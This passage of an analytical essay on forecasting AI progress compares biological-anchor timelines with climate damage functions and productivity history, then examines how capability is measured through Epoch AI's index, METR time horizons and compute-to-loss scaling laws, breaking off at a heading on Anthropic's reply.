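Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation where Cotra worked, defends a more modest use of the method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he grants that the method treats compute as the only serious obstacle and that engineers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way it describes. But Cotra projects that by 2060 companies could afford even some absurdly large training runs, so Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if nobody had succeeded by then. He put the chance that somebody would at 50 per cent. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objects that Yudkowsky portrays the method as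 assuming that AI would arrive through present techniques.

Exponential growth makes this kind of bounding possible. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than three years, and the table's full range spans only twelve years. The growth rate matters more than the choice of comparison, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error in Cotra's date to the growth rate. However, the upper bound of 10^41 counts only the computation done by nervous systems. It leaves out the world in which evolution tested them, and Cotra simply assumes that researchers will have suitable data and environments.

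Exponential growth does not limit the error in a forecast of benefit in this way. An error in k, the elasticity of value to compute, has a larger effect with each increase in compute, and facts about brains don't help to estimate k.

### The damage function

Climate economists have worked with a similar gap since the early 1990s. The last step of their integrated assessment models, from warming to lost output, is the *damage function*. In DICE, the model built by the economist William Nordhaus, it has the form

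L = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

where T is the warming in degrees and L is the share of output that remains. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, complains that modellers made this formula up. Economists can at least argue from physics about how far temperatures will rise, he writes, but for damages "there is no theory and no data that we can draw from". Someone who expected damages to rise faster could replace the square with a cube.

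We can calculate what that would do by setting π₁ to zero and choosing π₂ in each version so that two degrees of warming reduces output by 2 per cent.

| Warming | Output lost with T² | Output lost with T³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2°C | 2% | 2% |
| 4°C | 7.5% | 14% |
| 6°C | 16% | 36% |

The two versions barely differ over the range people have experienced. Weather records can't easily show which is right, because they cover small, short-lived changes rather than decades of temperatures five degrees higher.

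Modellers usually handle uncertainty by giving each parameter a probability distribution and running the model thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck thinks this achieves nothing when the formula and the distributions are both arbitrary. He had earlier found that three plausible distributions for warming, all with the same mean and variance, implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid it.

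His other main criticism is that modellers are free to choose their inputs. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, contrasts Nordhaus, who put the social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide at around $20 or less, with Nicholas Stern, who put it above $200. Much of the difference comes from how they weigh the future. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, Nordhaus's settings give a discount rate of 5.5 per cent a year and Stern's give about 2 per cent, so a loss a century away counts about 29 times as much for Stern. This problem affects AI forecasts less, because the value of a gain ten years away differs by a factor of only 1.4 between the same two rates.

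Defenders of the models reply that every model simplifies, that a poor model is better than none, and that experts without one still rely on a mental model that nobody else can inspect. Pindyck accepts that the models are good for teaching and keeping an argument consistent. He objects to using them for precise policy advice because he thinks a complicated program makes opinion look like science.

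A better reply is that economists can collect the data. In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (2022), Tamma Carleton and colleagues used death records from 40 countries to estimate how heat and cold affect mortality, allowing for how richer and hotter places adapt. Work of this kind still has to extrapolate to temperatures nobody has lived through, but it shows that the problem of "no data" in 2015 was not permanent.

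The link from capability to benefit is in much the same position as the damage function was then. Suppose one forecaster calculates value as V = 10^(0.3I) and another as V = 10^(0.1I²), where I counts tenfold increases in compute. Their figures never differ by more than a factor of 1.7 over the first three increases, and they agree at the third. After six increases, they differ by a factor of 63. *GATE*'s straight automation line has the same weakness, and trying thousands of parameter values won't show whether the line should be straight.

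AI capability is harder to measure than temperature because it has no natural unit. But the effects of AI are much easier to test than the effects of warming. A researcher can give AI to half the workers in a firm, chosen at random, and compare the results within weeks, while nobody can randomly assign a warmer climate to a group of countries.

### Steam, electricity and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), arguing that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing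 productivity surged over the next decade.

The delay had a lot to do with how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power down to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and left everything else alone, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. All this required new factories, and owners had little reason to scrap old ones that still worked.

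Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this story into a theory of measurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its processes around a new technology. Output drops to 90 while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The ten workers are building something valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count their work as investment. Later all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity then overstates the improvement, because statisticians don't count the redesign as an input either. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

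The three economists used stock-market values to infer how much of this hidden investment accompanied American firms' computers and software. When they included it, productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 per cent higher than the official figure. This is some evidence for the theory in the case of computers, though stock prices are a rough guide to the value of a reorganisation.

David also made his comparison before the outcome, which counts in its favour. American labour productivity growth roughly doubled after 1995, from about 1.5 to 3 per cent a year, then slowed again after 2004. But he could not have predicted the 1995 start date from the history of electricity, and the delays vary a good deal between technologies.

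| Technology | Starting point | Clear effect on productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | James Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | About 60 years |
| Electricity in the US | First power stations, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers in the US | First microprocessor, 1971 | After 1995 | About 25 years |

The date for steam follows Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), which found that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830 and only about 0.4 percentage points a year at its peak, between 1850 and 1870. The trend in the last column, which would suggest a delay of ten or fifteen years for AI, depends on the starting dates chosen. If the computer age began with the first commercial machines in 1951, the delay was 44 years, longer than for electricity.

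Part of the mechanism clearly carries over to AI, since firms have to rearrange work to get much out of it. Other parts don't, because AI reaches offices through existing internet connections and may be able to do some of the redesigning itself. Both differences point to a shorter delay, though rules on liability and professional licensing could lengthen it.

The J-curve is also too easy to fit to a technology that disappoints. Nuclear power stations began selling electricity in the 1950s, and for decades afterwards an enthusiast could have described their modest economic effect as the bottom of a J. One would expect flat productivity figures from a technology that will raise productivity later and also from one that never will. To tell them apart, an economist needs independent evidence that firms are making the hidden investment. The usual examples of steam, electricity and computers are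 also all technologies already known to have succeeded.

### Research effort and falling prices

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For half a century the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by the time of the study each doubling took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity fell in crop yields and medicine, and that it halved about every 13 years across the American economy.

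The direction of the effect is consistent enough that anyone who expects AI research to be an exception should explain why, but its size varies widely. Each doubling of chip performance cut research productivity by about 13 per cent, while a doubling of total factor productivity in the economy as a whole cut it by almost 90 per cent. *GATE* assumes about 20 per cent for AI software, which is close to the figure for chips. A modeller who used the economy-wide figure instead would get a very different forecast.

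Even a comparison within AI can give the wrong number, including when the two cases share a mechanism and the forecaster chose the comparison in advance. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra estimated the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months. She assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI. Later estimates for leading models put the improvement at about threefold a year, nearly twice the annual rate in the image study.

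The most recent comparison is of prices. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance fell by 47 per cent a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year (reported in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It fell four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. If those multiples compare exponential rates, the cost of AI halves about every three months, compared with 13 months for sequencing and nearly five years for batteries.

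However, the chart covers 2021 to 2026 for AI but 2001 to 2022 for sequencing, which had its own burst of rapid progress. The cost of sequencing a genome fell about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2011, or roughly fivefold a year, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Compared with sequencing in those years, AI's lead shrinks from four times to about one and a half times. AI may still hold the record, but nobody knows yet whether its present rate is a burst or a long-run trend.

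How fast a price falls is a poor guide to how much people benefit. Electricity got cheaper far more slowly than DNA sequencing but changed daily life far more. The benefit depends on how much more people use something as it gets cheaper and how much that extra use is worth to them, and price data alone don't show either.

### When there is nothing better

Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, called Cotra's method the best available way to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, while admitting that it had little history behind it. Critics sometimes underestimate the case for this view, since companies and governments have to make decisions about AI before the data exist. People who refuse to use an explicit analogy generally rely on an unstated one, often the assumption that next year will be like last year. Others can at least criticize an explicit analogy, as Yudkowsky did.

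Forecasts that leave out the analogy also involve guesswork. In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that replaced the brain with a measured scaling law and a test of how much text a judge would need to read to tell an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. The calculation requires a figure for how much slower human judges are than a perfect one. Epoch AI had no reliable data, so it polled its own staff and got a median of 53 times, with most of the probability between 10 and 290. It called this perhaps the most subjective of its parameters.

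Even Yudkowsky draws one conclusion from the brain, that human-level AI must be possible because brains already do what it would have to do. One example is enough to prove that something is possible, and the differences between brains and chips don't weaken the proof. History can also suggest the shape of a curve, such as an early dip in productivity or rising research costs, and a range of delays to plan for. A forecaster who allows for such delays wouldn't treat two or three flat years as proof that AI has no economic value.

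An analogy is not enough to establish coefficients or dates. Both depend on details that differ between cases, which is why each doubling of economy-wide productivity reduced research productivity much more than each doubling of chip performance did. Dates also depend on where one starts counting, so the delay for computers can be 25 years or 44. A modeller can still use numbers from past cases to set a wide starting range, if the range covers the spread among those cases and the modeller reports results with and without the borrowed numbers. For climate policy, Pindyck similarly recommends expert opinion, perhaps with a simple model that outsiders can follow.

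Borrowed numbers should also be replaced once someone can measure the quantity directly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* already uses trends in AI performance instead of comparisons with the brain, although it considers the old brain-based forecasts surprisingly good compared with other predictions from the time. Estimates of the AI workforce are changing in a similar way. Epoch AI once derived them from the brain's operations, but Stewart reports a newer estimate by Jason Li, based on the chips that real AI agents need. The AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on leading models, enough to supply the working hours of 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The estimate measures hours, not the value of the work, and Stewart describes the demand for so many agents as an open question.

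## What do capability scores measure?

To replace borrowed coefficients with measured ones, a forecaster needs a number for capability. Test scores can supply one, but any single test soon stops being useful. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from history to genetics, GPT-3 got 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 got 86.4 per cent in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 per cent. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so these scores have hardly any room to rise. Harder exams have replaced MMLU, but their scores don't show how much better the new models are than the old ones.

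Epoch AI gets round this by combining many tests into one index, and METR does it by rating tasks according to how long they take people. (Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, also works over a long range, but it is further from anything people want done.)

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index uses a method much like the one exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each AI model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b (a standard test) has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

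score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

An example with two models shows how scores from different tests can be placed on one scale. An easy test has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Model A scores 88 per cent on it, and since σ(2) = 0.88, A's capability is 2. A also scores 27 per cent on a hard test with slope 2. Since σ(−1) = 0.27, 2 × (2 − D) = −1, so the hard test's difficulty, D, is 2.5. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 73 per cent, so 2 × (C − 2.5) = 1 and B's capability, C, is 3. B is therefore one unit ahead of A and should score about 95 per cent on the easy test,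 which it never took.

The slope of the hard test has to be estimated from other models that took both tests, and the estimates of difficulty and capability depend heavily on it. If the slope were 1 instead of 2, the same scores would put the test's difficulty at 3 and B's capability at 4, doubling B's lead over A.

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best reproduce the observed scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scores don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. The predictions stay the same if one adds the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if one doubles them all and halves every slope. The paper sets both by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a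 difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI's published index uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150 (Lewis 2026, *General capability*). Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Stewart reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

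A single number per model summarises benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation on average. But a single number hides differences that matter for forecasting economic value. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software engineering tests Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The formula also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and nearly all the data therefore come from the flat bottom of the curve.

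### METR's time horizon

METR uses the same kind of curve but gets the difficulty of each task from people. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most of them takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

probability of success = σ(β × (log2(h) − log2(t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent. Suppose h is two hours and the slope β is 0.7. The predicted success rate is 67 per cent on one-hour tasks, 33 per cent on four-hour tasks and 20 per cent on eight-hour tasks. The horizon for 80 per cent success would be half an hour.

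Unlike the index, a time horizon has a unit, but the unit is easy to misread. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long people take to do them, and AI models usually finish them several times faster. Length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do half of everything that takes people two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

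The times also depend on who does the work. METR's testers are skilled but new to each project. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from METR's code. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take one of those engineers about 12 minutes.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models had reached about one hour in March 2025. Horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, now double about every 3.6 months.

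METR needed the new tasks because its existing set couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A model has to fail at some of the long tasks before anyone can put an upper limit on its horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14 and a half hours, to 8 or 20. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt them, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more.

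Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty, but METR's intervals treat those times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that allowing for these errors widens the intervals by 14 per cent. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

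The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of his analysis, which makes it much more robust than the horizons. But he couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the doubling time could be wrong too.

### Tests built from paid work

METR itself lists ways in which its tasks are neater than most jobs. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other people, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are so unrealistic and the people timed on them were a small, unrepresentative sample. That seems too strong, since the tasks do rank AI models sensibly, but the objection is a good reason to test AI on work that somebody has paid for.

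OpenAI's GDPval (2025) does this with tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare an AI model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At its launch in September 2025, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures how many of 240 freelance projects an AI agent completes well enough for a reasonable client to accept the result. In October 2025, the best agent's share was 2.5 per cent. Both figures predate several generations of models, so they don't describe what AI can do now. But they came out a month apart, and the difference between them shows how much a score depends on whether the test consists of well-specified assignments or entire projects.

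More recent results also show AI doing worse on real work than on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's AI agents succeed at its own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

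Fitting METR's curve to those two bands, with midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which means it doubled roughly every five months. This estimate is very crude because each curve rests on only two points, but it suggests that horizons on OpenAI's everyday research are growing somewhat more slowly than METR's, and that their level is about a twelfth of METR's highest figure. The blog post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from data of this kind that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. A milder conclusion is that METR measures clean tasks, so anyone who uses its figures to value ordinary work has to discount them heavily. If the gap keeps growing, as the post argues, the discount will have to grow too.

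### Linear on which scale?

Scores can rank models, but a claim about the speed of progress also requires equal differences in score to represent equal differences in capability. Even a perfect test would not guarantee this, and Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI meets the condition.

For the Epoch index, a little algebra makes the point. Replace each capability C with K = e^C, and each difficulty D with L = e^D. The formula for the score becomes

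score = K^α / (K^α + L^α)

which gives exactly the same prediction for every model on every benchmark. No test result could ever favour C over K. The same is true of any other transformation that preserves the order of the models, provided one adjusts the curve to match. The usual S-curve does pick out one scale, but statisticians chose that curve by convention.

The choice changes what progress looks like. The 2025 paper found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, in a roughly straight line. It also found that capability predicts time horizons quite well (R² = 0.85), through the formula

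horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, which matches the figures Timothy B. Lee quotes from METR's chart. The match isn't an independent check, because the paper fitted the formula to METR's data. The table follows a model series whose capability starts at 2 and rises by 0.55 a year.

| Year | Capability (C) | Implied time horizon | Natural logarithm of C |
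|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 16 minutes | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.55 | 2.1 hours | 0.94 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 16 hours | 1.13 |
| 3 | 3.65 | 121 hours | 1.29 |

Progress is steady in the second column, accelerates rapidly in the third and slows in the last, though all three columns describe the same test results for the same models.

The time horizon is measured in real units, hours, but neither it nor its logarithm measures capability in equal steps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to hours, that single update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Taking the logarithm avoids that conclusion, but the steps are still unequal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems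 on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some claims about the speed of progress remain true when the scale changes. If the speed suddenly doubles on one scale, it also doubles on any smooth rescaling, because the models just before and just after the change are at the same point on the scale. Epoch AI has found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a test called WeirdML. On the index, the change came around the middle of 2024.

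Lewis suggests that changes in the tests could have caused some of this. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared around the same time as the first reasoning models, and he finds that their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. If the statistical method underestimates these slopes, it will overestimate the distance between new models, as it did for B in the example above. He says his evidence is far from conclusive.

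Comparisons between two long periods depend more on the choice of scale, because the models in each period score at different levels. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the comparison uses progress on the Epoch index. The same test results would give a smaller ratio on the scale in the last column of the table, and a far larger one if measured in hours.

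### Joining two links

As with Altman's formula, the arbitrary units cancel when a forecaster multiplies the two links, but only if both use the same scale for capability.

Suppose one study finds that a tenfold increase in compute doubles the time horizon three times, and another finds that each doubling raises value by 26 per cent. The tenfold increase then multiplies value by 1.26³, or about 2, so k, the elasticity of value to compute, is 0.30.

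But the compute study might have used version 1.0 of METR's test and the value study version 1.1. For version 1.1, in January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems with results on both versions and found that each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390).

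The forecaster can convert either study.

- On version 1.1, ten times the compute brings 3 × 1.206 = 3.62 doublings. Each is worth 26 per cent, so value rises by a factor of 1.26^3.62 = 2.31.
- On version 1.0, there are three doublings. Each is worth 1.26^1.206 = 1.32, so value rises by a factor of 1.32³, which is again 2.31.

The units cancel, so k is 0.36 on both versions. Someone who multiplied the published figures without converting them would get 0.30. After six tenfold increases in compute, that mistake would reduce the predicted increase in value from 151-fold to 64-fold. Even with the conversion, the predicted increase ranges from 70-fold to 324-fold across Costa's confidence interval.

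These were two versions of one test by one organisation. Converting between the Epoch index and a time horizon, or between a time horizon and performance in a real office, is less certain. A coefficient "per point" from the 2025 paper can't be applied to the published index without rescaling, since GPT-5 scores 2.65 on one and 150 on the other. And if Fithian is right about short tasks, two studies can use the same version of METR's test and still not be comparable, because one measured the increase from 3 to 30 minutes and the other the increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

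### How much data there is to join

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from compute but found that the public data couldn't support a forecast, so his paper became an audit of the data. It covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026, including 27 closed systems and 35 with weights that anyone can download.

| | Closed systems (27) | Downloadable systems (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Have an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
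| Have a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Have both | 7 | 0 |

Only seven systems could be used to relate compute to time horizons directly. None of the closed systems released in 2026 has a compute estimate. The gaps depend on what companies decide to disclose, so a forecaster can't assume the seven are typical of the rest.

Costa's comparison of MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, illustrates the problem of scales. If the successor shifted every system's score by the same amount, a line relating the two sets of scores would have a slope of 1. For the six systems with both scores, the slope is 0.98 when he transforms the scores with the S-curve that the Epoch index uses, 1.31 with raw percentages and 1.98 with their logarithms. Six or seven systems are also enough to detect only a large mismatch. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 per cent departure from a slope of 1 would take roughly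 23 to 31 systems with scores on both tests.

The measurements also come from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73 per cent) come from METR's time horizon programme. These results share tasks and human testers, so a mistake in the tasks or by the testers could affect all 52.

Costa chose the systems for their importance and for his intended analysis, and he warns that they aren't a census, so the percentages describe only his sample. The overlap in that sample may be smaller than it needs to be. METR's list of updates includes horizons for several downloadable models, such as DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, although some of those results may exist only for the older version of its test. Testing more such models would fill the gap with fairly little effort, since every downloadable system in the audit already has a compute estimate. Costa recommends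 regularly retesting a fixed group of downloadable models, which would also help researchers link each new version of a test to the last.

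## How well does training compute predict capability?

Costa's seven systems are too few to show how time horizons depend on compute. Researchers know much more about how compute affects pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text. For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is always one half, the loss is 0.69. Even an ideal model would have a loss above zero, because a sentence can usually continue in several reasonable ways.

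### The scaling law for loss

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after the large model that DeepMind designed with its help:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, because each token requires roughly six operations per parameter.

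Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

The other rows of the table assume that parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion.

| Compute | Predicted loss | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.94 | 0.247 |
| 10 times as much | 1.86 | 0.175 |
| 100 times as much | 1.81 | 0.124 |
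| 10,000 times as much | 1.75 | 0.062 |

The part above the floor follows a power law in compute, shrinking by about 29 per cent with every tenfold increase (an elasticity of about −0.15).

Compute predicts loss only if the developer divides it sensibly between model size and training text. If DeepMind had used the same compute to train a model ten times as large on a tenth as much text, the formula would give a loss of 2.04. A balanced run would reach that loss with a tenth of the compute.

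The floor is also less certain than it appears in the formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the same equation to data recovered from a chart in the DeepMind paper and got a floor of 1.82. At Chinchilla's size, the losses predicted by the two versions differ by less than 0.04. With 100 times the compute, however, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.81, which no amount of compute could achieve under the new version.

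Such forecasts work well over shorter distances, even when the forecaster commits to a number in advance. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a test by Marin, an open AI research project. The team published a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active at a time, and then trained it with 10^23 FLOP. The final loss was lower, so the model did slightly better than predicted.

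### From loss to test scores

Whether a model's loss predicts its capability depends on what else stays the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models that had reached the same loss despite differing in number of parameters and amount of training text. Their test scores were about the same too, provided that the models shared the same architecture, source of text and way of dividing text into tokens. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold.

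A single test score is harder to forecast than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explained one reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 30 per cent and no wrong answer more than 25, so it gets the question right. A larger model might give the right answer 40 per cent but one wrong answer 45, so it gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the right answer is lower (0.92 compared with 1.20). Across five families of models and twelve tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the relationship with compute weakened at each step in converting probabilities to scores.

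Averaging over many questions cancels some of these accidents. David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) forecast scores for models with ten times the compute of those used to fit the forecasts. The average error was 6 percentage points on a broad collection of reasoning tasks but 18 points on individual tasks. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had smaller errors under more controlled conditions. It used small models, trained with 1 per cent of the target models' compute, to predict loss from model and data size, then accuracy from loss. On four multiple-choice tests, its predictions were within 2 points for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

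Researchers have since skipped the middle step of predicting loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, ln(1/accuracy) falls as a power of compute on several popular tests. For example, if a model scores 50 per cent and each tenfold increase in compute cuts ln(1/accuracy) by 30 per cent, a model with ten times the compute should score 62 per cent, and one with a hundred times should score 71 per cent. In experiments from 2025, this method extrapolated better than the two-step version, in which an error in predicted loss carries over into predicted accuracy. But the largest models in those experiments had 17 billion parameters and trained on at most 350 billion tokens, which takes no more than about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, several hundred times less than GPT-4.

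Reporting only the tests that scale predictably can also make capability look easier to forecast than it is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to an experiment, such as using a different text to measure loss, could change the trend completely.

All these forecasts concern models built with similar methods. Training compute predicts capability less closely when the models come from different companies. Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?* reports that in early 2025, Epoch AI's Ege Erdil judged xAI's Grok 3 to be only "somewhat better" than the best rival models despite using at least ten times the training compute. He attributed this to xAI's less efficient methods.

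### OpenAI publishes its losses

Until November 2026, the leading companies published almost none of their loss figures. Then Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* to release a series going back to GPT-3.5, in support of his proposal for common limits. His measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. Perplexity is e^L, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

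| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities" |

These losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.94 mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary text, so the two sets of figures can't be compared.

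Pachocki argues that loss remains informative as tests become less so. Loss has also kept falling as models gained abilities that nobody had designed into them. When OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began solving open mathematical problems that the company had been giving its models for more than a year.

The last column of the table is difficult to forecast, though. Pachocki acknowledges that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. The labels on the first three rows were added afterwards. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, accepts that the jump in mathematics happened but asks how much of it was due to lower loss, since nearly everything about these models improves over time.

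### Anthropic's reply

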